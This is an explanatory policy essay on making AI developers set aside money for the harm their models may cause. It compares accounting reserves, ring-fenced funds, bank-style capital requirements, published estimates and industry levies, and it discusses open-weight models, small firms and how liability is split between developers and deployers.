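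State laws so far mainly require developers to provide information. California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and, from January 2027, within 72 hours in New York, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). None of these rules requires a developer to prove that it could pay for harm it might cause. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that California caps fines under its act at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Victims can still sue for damages.

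### A bank-style capital rule

The closest proposal to an expected-loss reserve comes from a former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI. It would require AI developers to hold capital in proportion to the risk that their models do not behave as intended. Developers would hold capital equal to 1–3% of a model's token revenue for a narrow system whose outputs a computer can formally verify, 5–10% for a general model that outside testers have examined, and 20–35% or more for a powerful model whose reasoning nobody can verify.

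These percentages are illustrative and not based on any estimate of losses. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic would have sales of about $68 billion a year. Even if all of that counted as token revenue, 35% would be about $24 billion, less than a fifth of the company's cash. The rule would change little at the richest developer unless the money had to stay in a separate account. It would still reward testing, since moving from a 20% charge to a 10% one would cut Anthropic's requirement by $6.8 billion.

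A critic of the proposal objected that banks and AI developers are too different. Banks lend to the rest of the economy, so their failure spreads financial losses directly, while people who worry about AI mostly fear deaths and lost livelihoods. The trader agreed that the non-financial harm matters more, but replied that policymakers can control a financial cost.

Bank rules offer a better reply, because they also require capital for "operational risk". This covers losses from failed systems, staff mistakes, fraud and lawsuits, none of which depends on lending. The Basel Committee's current formula starts from a measure of the bank's income. The bank needs 12% of the first €1 billion, 15% of the next €29 billion and 18% of anything above that. A developer with €50 billion on the same measure would need

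(12% × €1 billion) + (15% × €29 billion) + (18% × €20 billion) = €8.07 billion

The formula then adjusts this figure based on the bank's average losses over ten years, and no AI developer has a ten-year loss record for its current products.

The objection is partly right. Supervisors want banks to survive a lawsuit or a computer failure because depositors and borrowers depend on them, and few people would be hurt in the same way if a chatbot company closed. Insurance is a closer precedent, since insurers must hold capital so that they can pay claims. A capital rule for AI would need the same purpose, so it would have to specify whose claims the capital protects.

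### Five designs

Suppose that at the end of its financial year, a developer expects $15 million in claims for harm its model has already caused and another $35 million in claims from next year's use of the same model. There is also a small chance of a $100 billion catastrophe. The developer could face any of five requirements.

| Design | Harm it suits | Who sets the figure | How it fits with insurance | What triggers payment or release |
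|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | All four layers, including models not yet released | The developer, with an outside evaluator's review | Shows losses before and after insurance | No payment; new evidence leads to a new estimate |
| Accounting reserve | Filed claims and unreported harm; future use only if the rules change | Managers, checked by the auditor | The insurer's share is a separate asset | The developer pays a claim, or the claim fails or expires |
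| Ring-fenced fund | Harm already done and everyday harm from future use | A regulator | The fund pays first and insurance pays above it | A judgment, settlement or approved no-fault claim; any surplus returns after the deadline for claims |
| Capital requirement | Unusually large losses from released models | A regulator | Insurance lowers the requirement, up to a limit | Large losses use it up; the regulator acts if it falls below the minimum |
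| Industry levy | Catastrophes, and harm that nobody can trace to one developer | The legislature, or a mutual's board | Starts where each developer's own cover ends | An event or injury that the law defines |

A developer can publish its estimate of expected harm as a range, which suits a catastrophe whose yearly chance might be 0.1% or 1%. Anthropic's framework would already require a risk report every six months and a published review by an independent evaluator, who would say whether they disagreed with the report's conclusions. Adding a range in dollars would be a small step. Managers would have less reason to bias the estimate than if it reduced their profit, but they would still worry about the share price and about plaintiffs reading it. Publication would also give insurers some of the data that Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers lacked for cyberattacks.

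Accountants record an accounting reserve for the full liability and show any insurance payment separately. If an insurer should pay $9 million of the $15 million, American rules let the developer record that $9 million as an asset once payment is probable, which reduces its net expense to $6 million. International rules require payment to be virtually certain, so the expense may stay at $15 million for longer.

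Double counting becomes a problem when the reserve covers next year's harm. Suppose the developer pays a $40 million premium to insure all $35 million of expected harm, and a new rule also makes it reserve $35 million. It would then record $75 million of expenses for that harm. The rule would have to limit the reserve to losses the developer keeps, such as the deductible. It should also say when managers may release any unused reserve. A natural date is the end of the period in which people can sue, which is two or three years for personal injuries in many US states.

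A ring-fenced fund could serve as the deductible on an insurance policy. With $50 million in the fund and a policy that pays the next $300 million, a $400 million loss would leave $50 million for the developer's capital to absorb. A regulator that sized the fund as if there were no insurance, and also required insurance, would tie up money twice for the same claims. The fund adds little at a company with $131 billion in cash, which could pay everyday claims anyway. It would matter much more at a start-up that sells legal advice and might close before its clients discover mistakes in it.

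A regulator might require the developer to hold enough capital to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years, the standard for insurers in the European Union. If the regulator estimates that loss at $10 billion and the developer has already reserved $50 million, the developer would need $9.95 billion in capital. Insurance could reduce this requirement, but insurers may dispute a claim or pay late. Basel II let banks that used their own risk models offset at most 20% of their operational-risk capital requirement with insurance. Under the same limit, a $3 billion policy would lower the developer's requirement by only about $2 billion.

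If losses push capital below the minimum, the regulator could stop dividends or new releases until investors put in more money. A capital rule would therefore have the same procyclical effect seen at banks, though the public may want releases to halt after a serious accident.

An industry levy can pay victims from a shared fund when nobody knows whose model a criminal used, but it also weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Suppose six developers share all claims equally, and one saves $100 million by cutting tests, which adds $300 million to expected claims. That developer bears only $50 million of the added claims, so it gains $50 million, while the other five together lose $250 million. To prevent this, the fund would have to detect the cut and charge that developer the full $300 million. The other five would have good reason to inspect it because of their potential losses. This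 is the main advantage of a mutual, which its members own, over a flat-rate government tax.

### Small firms and open weights

A fixed requirement could protect the largest developers from competition. A $10 billion capital minimum is under 8% of Anthropic's cash, but most of its smaller rivals could not raise that much. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers whose models take more than 10^25 computing operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A reserve rule could use the same thresholds, which would spare small companies the kind of costs community banks complain about under CECL.

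But small companies are also the most likely to be unable to pay, so exempting them makes their victims less likely to be compensated. Modest compulsory insurance would suit them better than a requirement to hold capital, since policies of $25 million to $50 million already exist. Neither approach deals with a small developer whose model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a test based on a model's abilities may eventually make more sense.

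These proposals are harder to apply to developers that publish their model weights. Such developers may earn nothing when other people use the model, they have no logs from which to estimate harm, and they cannot withdraw the model. Weil thinks courts could plausibly hold them liable even if someone had modified the model somewhat. He sees no way to hold them liable if the release helps competitors catch up and a leading developer then rushes out an unsafe product.

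A levy could instead fall on the cloud companies that sell access to open models, since they do have revenue and usage records. It would miss people who run the models on their own machines, including criminals. The remaining option is to require a deposit before release, based on tests of what the model can do. A large deposit would amount to a ban for a university or a small company, and most open models pose too little risk to justify that. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, lawmakers would do better to debate a ban openly.

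### Moves abroad

Weil argues that a developer that moved to a country with weaker rules would still be liable wherever it hurt people. He accepts that victims may struggle to collect if the developer has no assets in their country, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

Even without a treaty, a country could require every developer that sells there to keep a ring-fenced fund there. Moving the head office would not avoid the cost, and local victims would have something to claim against. American states have long required many foreign reinsurers to hold collateral in the United States for the same reason. An accounting reserve does not offer this protection, because it does not require the developer to keep money in the country. A developer could still leave a small market to avoid the requirement, and the fund would not address model weights that anyone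 can download.

### False comfort and a price on harm

Investors and politicians may take a large reserve as a sign that a developer has paid for its risks, although a reserve against an unlikely catastrophe would cover only a small part of the damage. The developer could publish the worst case next to the reserve to show the gap, but that would not stop companies from doing paperwork instead of safety work. Schwarcz and Wolff expect that insurers would often help AI companies limit their liability, for example with symbolic safeguards, without making their systems much safer. Trout lists the risk that insurance displaces direct regulation among the main objections to his plan.

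A company that has set money aside for harm may also feel entitled to cause it. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). When day-care centres in Haifa began fining parents who collected their children late, the number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Many parents apparently came to see lateness as a service they could buy.

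A reserve differs from the fine because the developer pays nobody when it records one and receives no permission in return. Courts can still order the developer to withdraw a model, and prosecutors can still bring charges. The worry applies more to a levy combined with a cap on liability, where the developer does buy protection. Weil rejects the nuclear industry's cap for AI on similar grounds, because the cap helps compensate victims but does little to prevent a catastrophe. Strict liability also lets a company continue a harmful activity if it can afford the damages. Lawmakers who find a harm unacceptable at any price have to prohibit it, however large the developer's reserve is.

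### Developer or deployer?

Suppose a hospital uses a developer's model to sort urgent cases, and both organizations expect patients' claims to total $10 million. If each thinks the other will pay, neither records a reserve. If both reserve the full amount, their accounts show $20 million in reserves for $10 million of expected claims.

A developer that has promised by contract to cover the hospital's losses should hold the reserve, and Sellers reports that Anthropic has made some such promises without an upper limit. But a contract between the developer and the hospital does not bind patients, who may sue either one. In some US states, patients can collect their full damages from one defendant if the other is bankrupt. The developer and the hospital therefore each have to consider whether the other might be unable to pay.

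If a law made the developer solely liable, the developer would hold the whole reserve. The hospital would then have less reason to check the model's answers, and the developer would have to estimate harm that depends on the hospital's staff and patients. The former trader suggests that businesses that use AI could bear the cost instead, with developers competing to sell them safer models. That could work for a hospital group that can test several models before it buys. A restaurant with one chatbot can't run such tests, and it may have too little money to pay a customer who has a severe allergic reaction after the chatbot gives the wrong ingredients.
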